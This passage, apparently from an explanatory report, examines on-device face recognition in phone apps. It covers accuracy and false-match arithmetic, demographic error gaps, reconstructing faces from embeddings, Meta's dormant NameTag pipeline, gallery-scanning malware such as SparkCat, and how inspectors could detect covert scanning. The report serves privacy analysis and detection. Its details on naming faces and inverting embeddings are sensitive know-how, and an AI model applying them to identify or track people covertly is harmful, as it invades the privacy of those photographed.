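A phone that keeps its originals in the cloud may not have the pixels that an app needs. At 2 MB per photo, downloading 10,000 of them would take 20 GB, or about 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second, which is longer than the computing itself. Ente downloads missing originals, but only on a connection without a data limit. An app could avoid the download by using the smaller versions that iPhones normally keep when the originals are in iCloud. Those are good enough for a face that fills much of the picture, but not for people in the background.

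### Licences

Many face recognition models are free to download but not free to use in a product. UniFace, an open-source face analysis library, publishes a table of its models' licences. InsightFace, the project behind several widely used ArcFace models, allows commercial use of its code but restricts its trained models to non-commercial research. A company that wants to ship those models has to buy a licence, according to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*. The detector family that Ente uses is under the GPL, which can require developers to publish the source code of software built on it. According to UniFace, it is unsettled whether the GPL covers trained models. Ente already publishes its code, so the GPL is less of an obstacle for it than for a company with a closed-source app.

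Developers can choose models with less restrictive licences. EdgeFace has a permissive licence, and so do the two models in Nami, according to Wardy, another project that uses them. Arca uses an ArcFace-type model with a permissive licence. Arca's notes describe the detection models published with it as non-commercial, so Arca uses the phone's own face detection instead.

A permissive licence on a model may not be enough to allow commercial use, because the training pictures can carry their own restrictions. UniFace notes that the publishers of two common datasets, MS1M-V2 for recognition and WIDER FACE for detection, allow only non-commercial research. InsightFace, which distributes MS1M-V2, states that this also applies to models trained on it. Setyawan and colleagues list MS1M-V2 as the training data for the MobileFaceNet they tested, so a company that copied that version might need to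 retrain it on different data, even though the design is public.

These terms mostly deter companies large enough to be worth suing. They don't physically prevent a developer from putting a model in an app.

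## How accurate face recognition on a phone is, and when it can name someone

On clear pictures, the best networks for phones now recognise faces almost as well as much larger networks on servers. They do badly on tiny, blurred faces, and they miss many more matches when the match threshold is strict enough for searching among strangers. An app can name people only if it has a reference set of named faces. Even a small one, such as the pictures in the user's contacts, would probably let it name many of the people who appear often in the photo library.

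### What the benchmarks test

Researchers compare face recognition networks on standard collections of pictures. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), one of the oldest still in use, has 6,000 pairs of news photos from the web. In half of the pairs, both photos show the same person. The score is the share of pairs that the software correctly identifies as the same person or different people, so guessing would get about 50%. Setyawan and colleagues report 99.80% for the largest version of FaceLiVTv2, their network for phones, which means it got about 12 pairs wrong.

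LFW is now too easy to show which good networks are better. Scores on it have saturated, according to *TopoFR* (2024), a paper on training large face recognition networks. Other collections use the same kind of test with harder pairs. CP-LFW pairs photos with different head poses, and FaceLiVTv2 scores 93.07% on it, or about 416 wrong pairs in 6,000. CA-LFW pairs photos of people at different ages, AgeDB-30 pairs photos with a 30-year age gap, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

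The test on IJB-C, a collection from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, is closer to what an app would do with a photo library. It combines a person's photos and video frames into one embedding, then compares these combined embeddings. It includes about 15.6 million comparisons between different people, enough to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, FaceLiVTv2's true match rate is 96.59%. A single snapshot would probably match less reliably than a combined embedding, but an app that has already grouped a library's photos by person can combine them too.

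TinyFace tests how well software identifies very small faces, about 20 by 16 pixels on average. The software searches a reference set for each face. After extra training on 7,804 pictures from the same collection, FaceLiVTv2 ranked the right person first in 49.5% of searches and among the first 50 candidates in 65.0%. In a phone library, faces this small belong mostly to passers-by and people at the back of a crowd.

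The table sets these scores beside those of ResNet200-TopoFR, a network that needs 76 times as many operations per face:

| Benchmark | What it tests | FaceLiVTv2, largest version | ResNet200-TopoFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary news photos | 99.80% | 99.87% |
| AgeDB-30 | Photos 30 years apart | 98.02% | 98.82% |
| CFP-FP | Front view against profile | 98.26% | 99.45% |
| CA-LFW | Different ages | 96.00% | Not reported |
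| CP-LFW | Different poses | 93.07% | Not reported |
| IJB-B | True match rate at 1 in 10,000 | 95.18% | 96.56% |
| IJB-C | True match rate at 1 in 10,000 | 96.59% | 97.84% |
| TinyFace | Right person first, tiny faces | 49.5% | Not reported |

### How far phone networks lag behind server networks

Going by the scores in *TopoFR*, the phone network built by Setyawan and colleagues is 1.25 percentage points behind ResNet200-TopoFR on IJB-C and 1.38 points behind on IJB-B. It misses 3.4% of the true matches on IJB-C, while the larger network misses 2.2%. Setyawan and colleagues write that their network is 0.03 points ahead on IJB-C, but their table swaps the larger network's two scores, listing 97.84% for IJB-B and 96.56% for IJB-C.

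That is a small loss of accuracy for a network that needs less than a millisecond per face, but the gap may widen at stricter thresholds. ResNet200-TopoFR's true match rate on IJB-C drops only from 97.84% to 96.71% when the false match rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Setyawan and colleagues give figures for 1 in a million only for a smaller version of their network, whose true match rate falls from 95.99% to 80.22% on IJB-C and from 94.51% to 41.97% on IJB-B.

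The figures for 1 in a million are unreliable, though. IJB-B has about 8 million comparisons between different people, so roughly eight pairs set the threshold, and a few lookalikes or wrongly labelled pictures can sharply lower the score. Splitting the network's linear attention into five parallel parts instead of four barely changed the IJB-C score at 1 in 10,000 (95.67% instead of 95.99%), but lowered it from 80.22% to 62.97% at 1 in a million. The researchers chose the four-part version partly because of these results, so 80.22% is probably slightly too high.

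Training affects accuracy as much as size does. Setyawan and colleagues report that the smallest version of the group's 2025 phone network scored 82.5% on the IJB-C benchmark after 20 passes through the training pictures and 92.7% after 40. The extra training doesn't change the network's size or speed, so someone who finds a face recognition model in an app's files can't tell from its size how well it works.

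### How false matches add up

Multiplying the number of comparisons between different people by the false match rate gives the expected number of false matches. If every face in the library of 15,000 belonged to a different person, its 112.5 million pairs would produce about 11,000 false links at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 112 at 1 in a million. Four tasks that an app or its server might attempt compare as follows:

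| Task | Comparisons | False matches at 1 in 10,000 | False matches at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link all faces in a library | 112.5 million | About 11,000 | About 112 |
| Compare 60 groups of faces with 300 contact pictures | 18,000 | 1.8 | 0.018 |
| Compare one face with a million strangers | 1 million | 100 | 1 |
| Compare 60 groups with a million strangers | 60 million | 6,000 | 60 |

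Real libraries show the same people again and again, but this doesn't change the first row much. Suppose the 15,000 faces belong to 60 people with 250 pictures each. About 1.9 million of the pairs then show the same person, which leaves 110.6 million pairs of different people. At 1 in 10,000, those would produce about 11,060 false links. Even if half of all the faces belonged to one person, there would still be about 8,400 false links.

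The table also assumes that the people in the library are as easy to tell apart as those in the benchmark, which is less likely to hold. Family albums often include relatives who look alike, so the real number of false links is probably higher. The developer also has to choose the threshold using test pictures, and a threshold that gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 on those may give a different rate on a user's snapshots.

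False links do the most damage when software joins any two faces that match. Sixty people form 1,770 pairs, so 11,060 false links would average about six per pair, and the software would merge the whole album into one group. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, there would be about 111 false links, which, if spread evenly, would still be enough to connect nearly all 60 people. This is why gallery apps compare whole groups of faces rather than relying on single links.

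Missed matches matter less for grouping, because each picture of Lena has 249 others to match and needs to match only some of them. An app can therefore set a strict threshold, miss a fifth of the true pairs, and still get good groups. But a face so blurred or turned so far away that it matches none of the others ends up on its own.

### Searching among millions of people

For a stranger, the useful figure is the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person. If the comparisons are independent, the false match rate is *f* and the reference set holds *N* people, this chance is

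$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

If a phone searches a million people with a false match rate of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. To limit wrong results to one in 500 searches of 12 million people, the false match rate would have to be about 1 in 6 billion. The IJB-C benchmark can't measure a rate that low because it has only 15.6 million comparisons between different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large-scale tests of face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that sells face recognition to governments, announced that it had come first in NIST's largest test, a search of police mugshots of 12 million people. It also reported making over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 algorithm when matching visa photos with pictures taken at borders, but gave no actual error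 rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an earlier leader, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, failed to find the right person in 0.15% of searches.

A server can search a large face database quickly. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports that its algorithm searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

Good one-to-one accuracy is also common now. In NIST's separate test of whether two pictures show the same person, even the algorithm in 112th place missed 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photos at a false match rate of 1 in a million, according to Biometric Update's report on the March 2026 results, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The small phone network missed about 20% on IJB-C at the same false match rate, but part of this difference comes from the pictures, because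 IJB-C includes video frames and awkward angles.

NIST has warned against reading too much into its low error rates. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes them to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A guest laughing at the far end of a table is much harder to recognize. Some snapshots are nearly as good as mugshots, though, such as a portrait taken at arm's length with a recent phone, which has more than enough pixels and light.

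NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the formula above applies to software that compares the new face with each stored face separately. Other software adjusts each score to the rest of the reference set, or builds a searchable structure to avoid making every comparison. With some of these methods, the rate of wrong results stays roughly constant as the reference set grows. A company that wants to name strangers could use one of them on its server, so it might get fewer than the 100 false matches expected from a simple search.

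A search can also work without a threshold. According to NIST, police investigators have traditionally had the software return a fixed number of the most similar faces, which a person then checks. If the right person is in the reference set, they are usually on the list, unless the photo is poor or the face has aged. Otherwise, every face on the list belongs to someone else. An app could do the same by showing its user three faces and asking which one is Lena, and the user's answer would then be a label.

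### Who gets the wrong matches

The same threshold produces very different false match rates for different groups of people. In an experiment reported in its 2025 document, NIST searched 858,098 visa-style photos against border-crossing photos of 349,746 adults. It sorted people by sex and by region of birth, which it used as a stand-in for ethnicity because it had no finer data.

With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. Part of the difference came from the reference set, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so East Asian women had over three times as many chances of a false match. Per comparison, their false match rate was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so large differences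 aren't inevitable.

Age adds to this. NIST shows the results of one algorithm, from the developer Innovatrics, on good frontal portraits of people of the same sex, age group and country. At a single threshold, its false match rate was:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

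If an app used this algorithm to compare an older Nigerian woman's face with those of 20 other women of her age and country, it would find at least one wrong match in about 24% of searches. For a young Polish man compared with 20 other young Polish men, it would do so in about 1 in 800 searches. A developer who tested the app only on friends at the office might never notice the problem.

NIST found that false matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. It attributes this to training data that is not diverse enough and training that does nothing to equalise the rates. These differences appear even in high-quality portraits. Missed matches vary much less between groups, and some of that variation comes from photography. For example, a camera can underexpose darker skin, and tall people may look down into a fixed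 camera.

NIST tested algorithms from companies that sell to governments and businesses, and its results may not apply to a phone network. Setyawan and colleagues didn't test for differences between ethnic groups, because their benchmarks had no suitable labels. The nearest available evidence is from ResNet-200 networks trained on 42.5 million pictures for a public face recognition competition. *TopoFR* reports true match rates of 98.98% for South Asian, 98.71% for Caucasian, 97.97% for African and 92.85% for East Asian faces. The competition sets the false match rate separately for each group, so weaker recognition shows up as missed matches. In an app with one threshold for everyone, much of it would show up as false matches instead.

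Children in family albums are particularly hard to recognize. The same network's true match rate on children was 93.57%, even though the competition allows a false match rate 100 times higher for children than for the ethnic groups. NIST's experiment with sex and region of birth covered only adults. A toddler's face also changes within months, so apps often split one child's photos into several groups.

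### Age gaps, masks and blur

Benchmarks suggest that a phone network handles ageing in adults well. FaceLiVTv2 correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person for 98.02% of the pairs in AgeDB-30, even though the photos were taken 30 years apart. But the test uses equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs and a lenient threshold. At the strict thresholds needed for searching millions of people, old photos become a common cause of failure. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) traced most of the remaining errors of the best algorithms to ageing, injuries and poor pictures. For at least 5% of images, the correct match scored so low that a human would have had to check the result.

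Ageing is easier to handle in a photo library. An app with pictures of Lena from every year between 2012 and 2026 never has to match the first year directly with the last, because each year's pictures resemble those of the year before. A company with only a profile photo from 2012 would have to match it directly with a picture from 2026.

Masks hide the mouth and nose, which carry much of the information used to recognize a face. In the competition, the network in the *TopoFR* paper matched 93.96% of masked faces with unmasked pictures of the same people. Setyawan and colleagues say they did not test heavy masking. If someone wore a mask in many pictures from 2020 and 2021, some of those pictures may therefore be missing from that person's group.

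Blur and low resolution reduce accuracy more than age does. On TinyFace, the best network in Setyawan and colleagues' comparison put the right person first in 70.4% of searches. That network, which other researchers designed for low-resolution faces, needs about 8 billion operations per face, 26 times as many as FaceLiVTv2. It would still often fail to name someone in the background of a holiday photo. NIST found that poor pictures mainly cause missed matches. Whether they also widen the differences in false matches between groups depends on the algorithm, and NIST hasn't fully measured this. In its 2025 document, NIST adds that leading algorithms increasingly tolerate poor images, so blur may not protect people in the background for long.

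### Where the names come from

An app that has grouped a photo library by face can detect, for example, that one face appears in 640 pictures, often at the same address and often next to another face. It still has to get the person's name from another source, and there are several possible ones.

The user is the most reliable source of names for faces. Gallery apps ask people to name the faces in their albums, and a social or messaging app can collect the same information when someone tags a friend in a picture. Captions are less reliable, since a photo captioned "Lena's birthday" may show only her cake.

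The phone's address book pairs names with pictures, if the user has added any. An app needs separate permission to read contacts, which many messaging apps request for other reasons. False matches are rare with so few pictures. Comparing 60 groups of faces with 300 contact pictures produces about 1.8 false matches at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 and almost none at 1 in a million, assuming the network reaches those rates on these pictures. The app would still miss contacts whose picture doesn't show their face.

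The user's own name is usually the easiest to find, because an app with accounts often has it from the sign-up form, sometimes with a profile photo. Without a profile photo, the app can still guess which face is the user's. On an iPhone, the EXIF lens field shows whether the front or the back camera took a picture, and the face that appears in most of the front-camera pictures is probably the user's.

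A company's server is the most powerful source of names. A social network has its users' names, profile photos and friend lists, so it can look for a face from someone's library among that person's friends first, without searching all its users. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false matches is 100 in a search of a million strangers and 0.05 in a search of 500 friends. Meta, whose NameTag the next section covers, has this kind of data.

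The company's app could even name people on the phone itself. At 2,048 bytes per embedding, a reference set of 500 friends takes up about 1 MB, which the app could download in a second. A set of a million people would take up about 2 GB, which most users would notice. An app that names friends this way wouldn't have to upload any face data from the user's photo library, but the company would need to have computed the friends' embeddings beforehand.

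Names can also spread from one phone to another. If Lena's uncle labels her face in his library and the app sends the label and the embedding to a server, the company can name Lena in the libraries of people who never labelled her, even if she has no account. The accuracy figures don't rule this out, because most people appear only in the libraries of a limited circle of family, friends and colleagues, so each search is small.

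### What an embedding gives away

Some apps might upload face embeddings instead of photos and present this as protecting privacy. This does protect a lot, since an embedding doesn't show the room behind the person, their clothes or anyone else in the picture. But it keeps what is needed to recognise the person, because the model that produces it is trained for that.

A server can compare embeddings as well as a phone can, and a company that ships its own network in its app can run the same network on its users' profile photos. If a million users each uploaded one embedding for each of the 12 people they photograph most, the company would have 12 million embeddings, or about 25 GB. ROC's algorithm searched a set of that size in 1.45 seconds. Even without names, the company could see that the same person appears in four users' libraries, which suggests that those users know each other. If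 it learned the person's name years later, it could attach the name to all the old records, because adults' faces change slowly and people can't replace them as they can a password.

Grouping photos by person before uploading the face data makes that data more useful for identifying someone. The average of 250 embeddings of Lena is less affected by bad light or an odd angle in any one picture, and IJB-C combines pictures for the same reason. Deleting the photos from the server, or never sending them, doesn't reduce the risk that the uploaded average could identify her.

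Someone who obtains an embedding can also turn it back into a face. The attacker runs the recognition network on many face pictures to get an embedding for each, then trains a second network to reconstruct the pictures from their embeddings. The attacker can often copy the recognition network from the app's files, and the attack can work without knowing how the network is built, as long as the attacker can run it.

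In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues rebuilt faces from embeddings of LFW pictures and checked whether a face recognition system accepted them. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 95.20% of the rebuilt faces matched the photo that the embedding came from, and 58.05% matched a different photo of the same person. The second figure is more useful for judging the risk, because an attacker would normally want to find or impersonate someone in other pictures.

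Image generators have since made the results more realistic. *Arc2Face* (Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that turns an ArcFace embedding into lifelike portraits of a person with that face, in many different poses. The embedding's 512 numbers can't store the 37,632 colour values of even a small face crop, so the generator invents the hair, lighting and background. The face itself is close enough to the original for recognition software, and often people who know the person, to recognise it.

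Encryption can prevent a company from matching face embeddings or reconstructing faces from them if the company doesn't have the key. Ente says its gallery app works this way. Ordinary encryption during the upload doesn't help, because the server decrypts the embeddings when they arrive. The company can then choose to match, store or delete them.

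## Face recognition and image scanning found in released apps

In 2026, researchers found a complete face recognition pipeline in Meta's phone app for its smart glasses, although Meta had not switched the feature on for users. Malware in both official app stores has secretly scanned photo libraries on the phone, but it looked for text, mainly the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. None of these inspections found an app secretly recognising faces in a user's gallery, though such an app could easily go unnoticed.

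### The face pipeline in Meta's glasses app

Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses have a camera and rely on a phone app, Meta AI, for their key features. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the app had contained core parts of a face recognition feature, called NameTag inside Meta, since January. The app would compare faces captured by the glasses with embeddings stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match.

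WIRED shared its findings with two outside researchers, who examined the app separately and reproduced key parts of the analysis. One was Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The other publishes under the pseudonym Buchodi and wrote up the technical details the same day. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, lists three models that the Android app had downloaded from Meta:

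| Model | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 3.4 MB | Finds the faces in an image |
| KPSAligner | 117 KB | Crops and aligns each face |
| SFace | 96 MB | Turns the face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers |

Together, the models take up about 100 MB. SCRFD and SFace are published designs, but Meta's SFace is more than twice the size of the public version and returns at least four times as many numbers, so Meta probably trained its own. Meta delivered the models through its own system, so someone who unpacked only the installation file from the app store could have missed them.

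The app also had a database with one table for people, including their names, and another for faces, each linked to a person. The database had an index that used cosine similarity to find the stored embedding most similar to a new one. The index was set up for embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the length that Meta's SFace model produces. The database is much better evidence of recognition than the models alone because, as Buchodi points out, many apps detect faces just to frame or focus a picture.

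The database was in a part of the app that Meta uses to sync data between devices, so Meta could have filled it remotely. Even with these longer embeddings, a reference set of 500 friends would take up only about 4 MB.

Buchodi tested the pipeline on a small 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault and ran it twice:

- With an empty index, the app showed no alert. It saved the cropped face and its embedding as two files in a folder called NameTagsPending.
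- With one embedding already in the index, the phone showed the notice "Person recognized" and gave Foucault's name. The app added nothing to the folder.

The pending folder was still there after the phone restarted, and Buchodi found that its contents were unencrypted. Anyone who later learned a person's name could attach it to the saved face. If Meta had released the feature in this form, Lena's uncle could have walked through a station wearing the glasses and collected the faces of strangers who had never used a Meta product.

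The test does not measure accuracy. An index of one face leaves almost no chance of a wrong match, and a face is much easier to recognize in a portrait of a single person than in a photo of a crowded street.

Buchodi started the pipeline by calling the app's internal handler directly with the test photo. On an ordinary account that Meta had not enrolled, the feature's screens did not appear, and the page the alert was supposed to open was missing from the app. Buchodi did not see Meta send any names or faces to the test account. The inspection therefore found working software that Meta had kept switched off, but no evidence that it had identified anyone for an ordinary user.

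WIRED reported more than 50 million downloads of the app. That total includes downloads by people who have since deleted it, so we can't tell from it how many phones held the three models.

### Meta's response

Meta had said in April that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing any face recognition. After the WIRED report, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, dismissed questions about how the system worked, saying "the feature does not exist". Users could not turn it on, so Stone's statement may be true of a finished product, but the pipeline existed and ran on a test photo.

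According to Gizmodo, Stone also complained that WIRED waited until its fourth paragraph to mention that the feature was not enabled. In that complaint, Stone did not dispute that the code was there.

The day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition libraries, the recognition process, the alert and the folder for unrecognised faces. WIRED found only fragments of the feature in the new version, including a label in an internal debugging menu and a link to the missing profile page. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Stone called the feature purely exploratory the following Monday and said that Meta had made no final decision.

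Meta did not answer WIRED's questions about the reason for the removal or its timing, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The headline states that Meta denied any connection with the report, but the article contains no such denial. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) of EFF credited public outcry for the removal.

The main open question is whose faces Meta would have put in the database. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the profiles, how long the app would keep the faces of unrecognised people, or whether it would send them to Meta's servers.

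In September 2026, two parents and their children sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) describes a proposed class action, possibly the same case, that accuses Meta of harvesting millions of photos from Facebook and Instagram without consent. Buchodi's inspection of the phone app could neither confirm nor refute these allegations.

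### What NameTag shows about photo libraries

NameTag shows that a company can put a complete face recognition pipeline into a popular app and leave it there for months before anyone reports it. Meta built it despite the obstacles described earlier, such as model size and the need for a reference set. It sent the large model separately, and the database had a place for names.

However, Meta built the feature for the glasses' camera. WIRED and Buchodi describe it as recognising people the wearer meets, and their findings don't show that the app read photos from the phone's library for this purpose.

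Adapting it to scan a photo gallery would probably take little work. The handler that Buchodi called accepted an ordinary image file, so the later steps did not need the glasses. An app would also need permission to read the photos and code that passes them to the models one by one. Malware has already scanned galleries this way with a different kind of model.

### SparkCat: searching the library for text

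In late 2024, the security company Kaspersky found malware, which it named SparkCat, that searched phone galleries for cryptocurrency recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that restores access to a crypto wallet, so anyone who has it can take the money. Many people keep theirs as a screenshot. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, published the findings in *Take my money* (2025).

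SparkCat was malware hidden inside other apps. One was ComeCome, a food delivery app for the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. When a user opened its customer support chat, the app asked for access to the gallery, which seemed reasonable because people often send pictures to support staff. SparkCat then used ML Kit, Google's standard toolkit for developers, to recognize text in the user's photos on the phone itself. It compared the text with keywords from the attackers' server and uploaded only the pictures that matched.

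On-device analysis helped the attackers by reducing how much data the malware had to send. Uploading a library of 10,000 photos would use about 20 GB of data, which could exhaust a user's data allowance. If five pictures contain the right words, the malware has to send only about 10 MB.

SparkCat selected pictures by searching their text for keywords in nine languages, including Chinese, English, French and Polish. It could also select them by the number and length of the words they contained, which helped when the text recognition made mistakes. The attackers received each picture along with the recognised text and details of the phone, according to Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play*. They could have changed the keywords to look for passwords or private messages instead.

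Kaspersky found SparkCat in ten apps on Google Play and eleven on Apple's App Store, where no one had found malware of this type before. Users had downloaded the Google Play apps more than 242,000 times. The number of victims could be lower, because that count includes people who refused access to their photos or had no recovery phrase in their gallery. It probably also includes downloads of earlier, clean versions, since the malware appeared in ComeCome only with version 2.0.0. But the number could also be higher, because Kaspersky gives no download figure for the App Store and infected apps were also available elsewhere.

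Some of the apps were bait, such as a group of similar AI messaging apps from one developer. Others seemed to come from legitimate businesses. Kaspersky could not tell whether their developers had added the malware deliberately or whether someone else had slipped it into a component they used. Some developers may therefore not have known that their apps scanned photos, which limits what users can learn from privacy labels.

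Limited access would have helped because SparkCat could read only the photos that the user had allowed. Someone who selected one picture of a damaged pizza would have exposed only that picture. Users probably granted more access because the request appeared necessary in context (Kaspersky, 2025).

### SparkKitty: taking the whole library

A few months later, Securelist (2025) described malware called SparkKitty, which Kaspersky believes is connected to SparkCat. Most versions uploaded every photo the app could read, kept a list of those already sent and, on iPhones, watched for new ones while the app was running.

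SparkKitty spread mainly through unofficial copies of TikTok, gambling apps and adult games, and mostly targeted people in China and Southeast Asia. It also reached Google Play, in a messaging app with cryptocurrency features that had over 10,000 installs, and the App Store, in a cryptocurrency tracker.

Kaspersky recorded one of the uploads, which contained the picture, information about the app and the phone, and identifiers for the user. The picture file still had an EXIF block. Kaspersky's extract does not show which fields were in the block, but if an iPhone photo with coordinates was uploaded unchanged, the attackers also got the location where it was taken.

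A related group of Android apps did use text recognition, and uploaded any picture with at least three lines that each contained a word of three or more letters. Among the ten volunteers in the *PAL-Bench* study of photo albums, the median share of photos with text was 17%. At that rate, a library of 10,000 photos would have about 1,700 with text, and probably a large part of them would pass this very loose filter.

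Kaspersky's analysts noticed that the fake TikTok app for iPhone asked for access to the photo gallery every time it started, which the real app does not do. The code they had examined so far never used the gallery, so they kept looking and found the malware inside a copy of a common networking library.

### Cases from 2026

SparkCat returned to both stores a year after its removal. In April, Kaspersky (2026) reported a new variant in two apps on the App Store and one on Google Play, including business messengers and a food delivery app. The Android version looked for keywords in Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The iPhone version looked for recovery phrases in English, so it could affect people in many more countries. Kaspersky gives no install numbers.

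According to a short threat summary by CraftedSignal (2026), the iPhone version now reads text with Vision, Apple's image analysis framework, instead of Google's toolkit. If so, an inspector would find no text recognition model in the app, because the model is part of iOS. A face recognition app could likewise use the phone's built-in face detection, as the photo app Arca does, but would still need its own embedding model to tell people apart.

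In July, The Block's *SparkKitty malware hidden in mobile apps scans photos* (2026) reported on an analysis of SparkKitty by Check Point, another security company. It mentions an Android app with over 10,000 downloads, the same figure Kaspersky gave in 2025, so this appears to be the earlier campaign.

In a recent case, the Italian firm Robco, which sells surveillance software to governments, hid its UltraMob spyware in MySupport, an iPhone app presented as a tool for testing call quality and internet connections. Mogg (2026) writes in *This Malware App Was On The iOS App Store* that the spyware started working when the user entered a code that supposedly unlocked a Pro version. It could then access photos, videos, contacts and the phone's location, and record through the microphone.

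MySupport was on the App Store from April until the end of September 2026 and had fewer than 5,000 downloads. Researchers from the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno found the app but could not confirm that the spyware had been activated on anyone's phone. Apple said it removed the app for collecting user data without disclosure.

UltraMob tricked people into granting the permissions it needed, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple's App Store* explains. The malware did not break the iPhone's protections. Neither account mentions image analysis. A spy who can copy a target's photos can run face recognition later on another computer, with larger models and without draining the phone's battery.

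### Whether anyone has documented covert face recognition

These cases come close to covert face recognition in a photo library, but each lacks a part of it:

| Case | Complete face pipeline | Read the photo library | Active in released apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameTag | Yes | Not shown | No |
| SparkCat | No, text recognition | Yes | Yes |
| SparkKitty | No, mostly took every picture | Yes | Yes |
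| UltraMob | None reported | Able to | Not confirmed |

Apps that group faces openly, such as Apple Photos and Ente, have the whole combination, but their users know about it.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such app exists. NameTag's code was in the app for about five months before WIRED reported it. SparkCat had been active for at least 11 months when Kaspersky published its findings, and SparkKitty for about 16 months. Analysts could look for the pictures that SparkCat and SparkKitty sent to a server, but an app that keeps its face groups on the phone would leave no such trace.

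A criminal who finds a recovery phrase can empty a cryptocurrency wallet at once, while a group of faces is useful only to someone who can name the people or sell what the photos reveal about them. A social network or advertising company would have more use for faces than a thief would, though it would also have more to lose if an inspector found the code. These different motives might explain why the known malware looks for text, but no one has tested this.

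### How an inspector would find it

To show that an app secretly recognises faces in a gallery, an inspector has to establish that the running app applies a face recognition model to the photos in it.

An inspector looking for models also has to check the files an app downloads after installation, as NameTag's models showed. Names can help identify them. Meta's delivery system listed the three models under names containing "facerec", and the files were named after published designs, such as SCRFD and SFace. A developer who wanted to hide a model would rename or encrypt it, as SparkCat's developers did with their text recognition component, so the inspector may have to wait until the app loads the model into memory.

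The model's input and output are harder to disguise. A network that takes an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers is probably a face recogniser. The inspector can check by running it on pictures of volunteers. If two pictures of the same person consistently score as much more similar than pictures of different people, the network can tell people apart. A network that only estimates age or adds a hat to a head would usually do badly on this test.

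Buchodi also recorded the state of the database before and after each run and noted which files appeared. An index whose entries are as long as the model's output suggests that the app keeps embeddings for comparison.

None of this shows that the app uses the model on the user's photos. To check, the inspector can run the app with Frida, a tool Kaspersky used to observe and change what SparkCat and SparkKitty did while they ran. The inspector would record each time the app opens a photo and each time it runs a model, including the operating system's own models.

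A controlled test would make the result easier to interpret. The inspector could set up two identical phones with 300 photos each, one with only landscapes and the other with pictures of ten volunteers, containing 500 faces in total. The inspector would grant the app full access on both phones, never open any feature that involves faces, and leave the phones charging for several nights. An app that secretly computes face embeddings should run its embedding model about 500 times on the second phone and hardly at all on the first.

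File sizes are a rougher check. The 500 embeddings would take up roughly 1 to 4 MB, depending on their length. But if the app keeps only an average embedding for each of the ten people, it might need just 20 KB, which would be easy to miss among ordinary app data.

Even this test could fail, because developers can make a feature depend on a condition the test phone does not meet. Meta had limited NameTag's screens to enrolled accounts, UltraMob waited for a code, and SparkCat's server could control whether the malware continued. Kaspersky needed several attempts before the iPhone version of SparkCat uploaded a picture. The inspector can force the hidden code to run, as Buchodi did, but that proves only that the code works.

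The findings therefore support different conclusions:

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The app asks for photos without an obvious reason | A closer look |
| It contains a face detection model | It can find faces, which is common and often harmless |
| It contains an embedding model and a matching index | It can compare faces with stored ones |
| Its code passes library photos to the embedding model | It has what it needs to scan the gallery |
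| It does this on a test phone without the inspector forcing it | It scans the gallery, at least under those conditions |
| Embeddings or groups appear in its traffic | The company receives the results |

Finding an embedding model in a photo app would not be enough to accuse its developer of covert scanning, since the app may group faces only when the user turns that on. A scan is covert if the app runs it without telling the user, so an inspector would also have to compare the app's behaviour with its settings, prompts and privacy policy.

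## What regulators and courts have decided

In November 2026, Italy fined Meta €805 million because its Facebook app for Android read people's photo galleries without proper consent. In Illinois, a lawsuit over face grouping in Apple Photos is heading for trial, while an appeals court has rejected a similar claim against Samsung. European rules protect the phone itself, so reading a gallery can be illegal even if no data leaves the phone. Liability under Illinois law depends on who holds the face data. None of these cases established that an app secretly recognised faces in a gallery.

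### Facebook's gallery suggestions

Since 2023, Facebook's Android app has had a feature called "Get suggestions from your gallery when you browse Facebook". While the user scrolls, the app shows photos and videos from the phone as ideas for posts.

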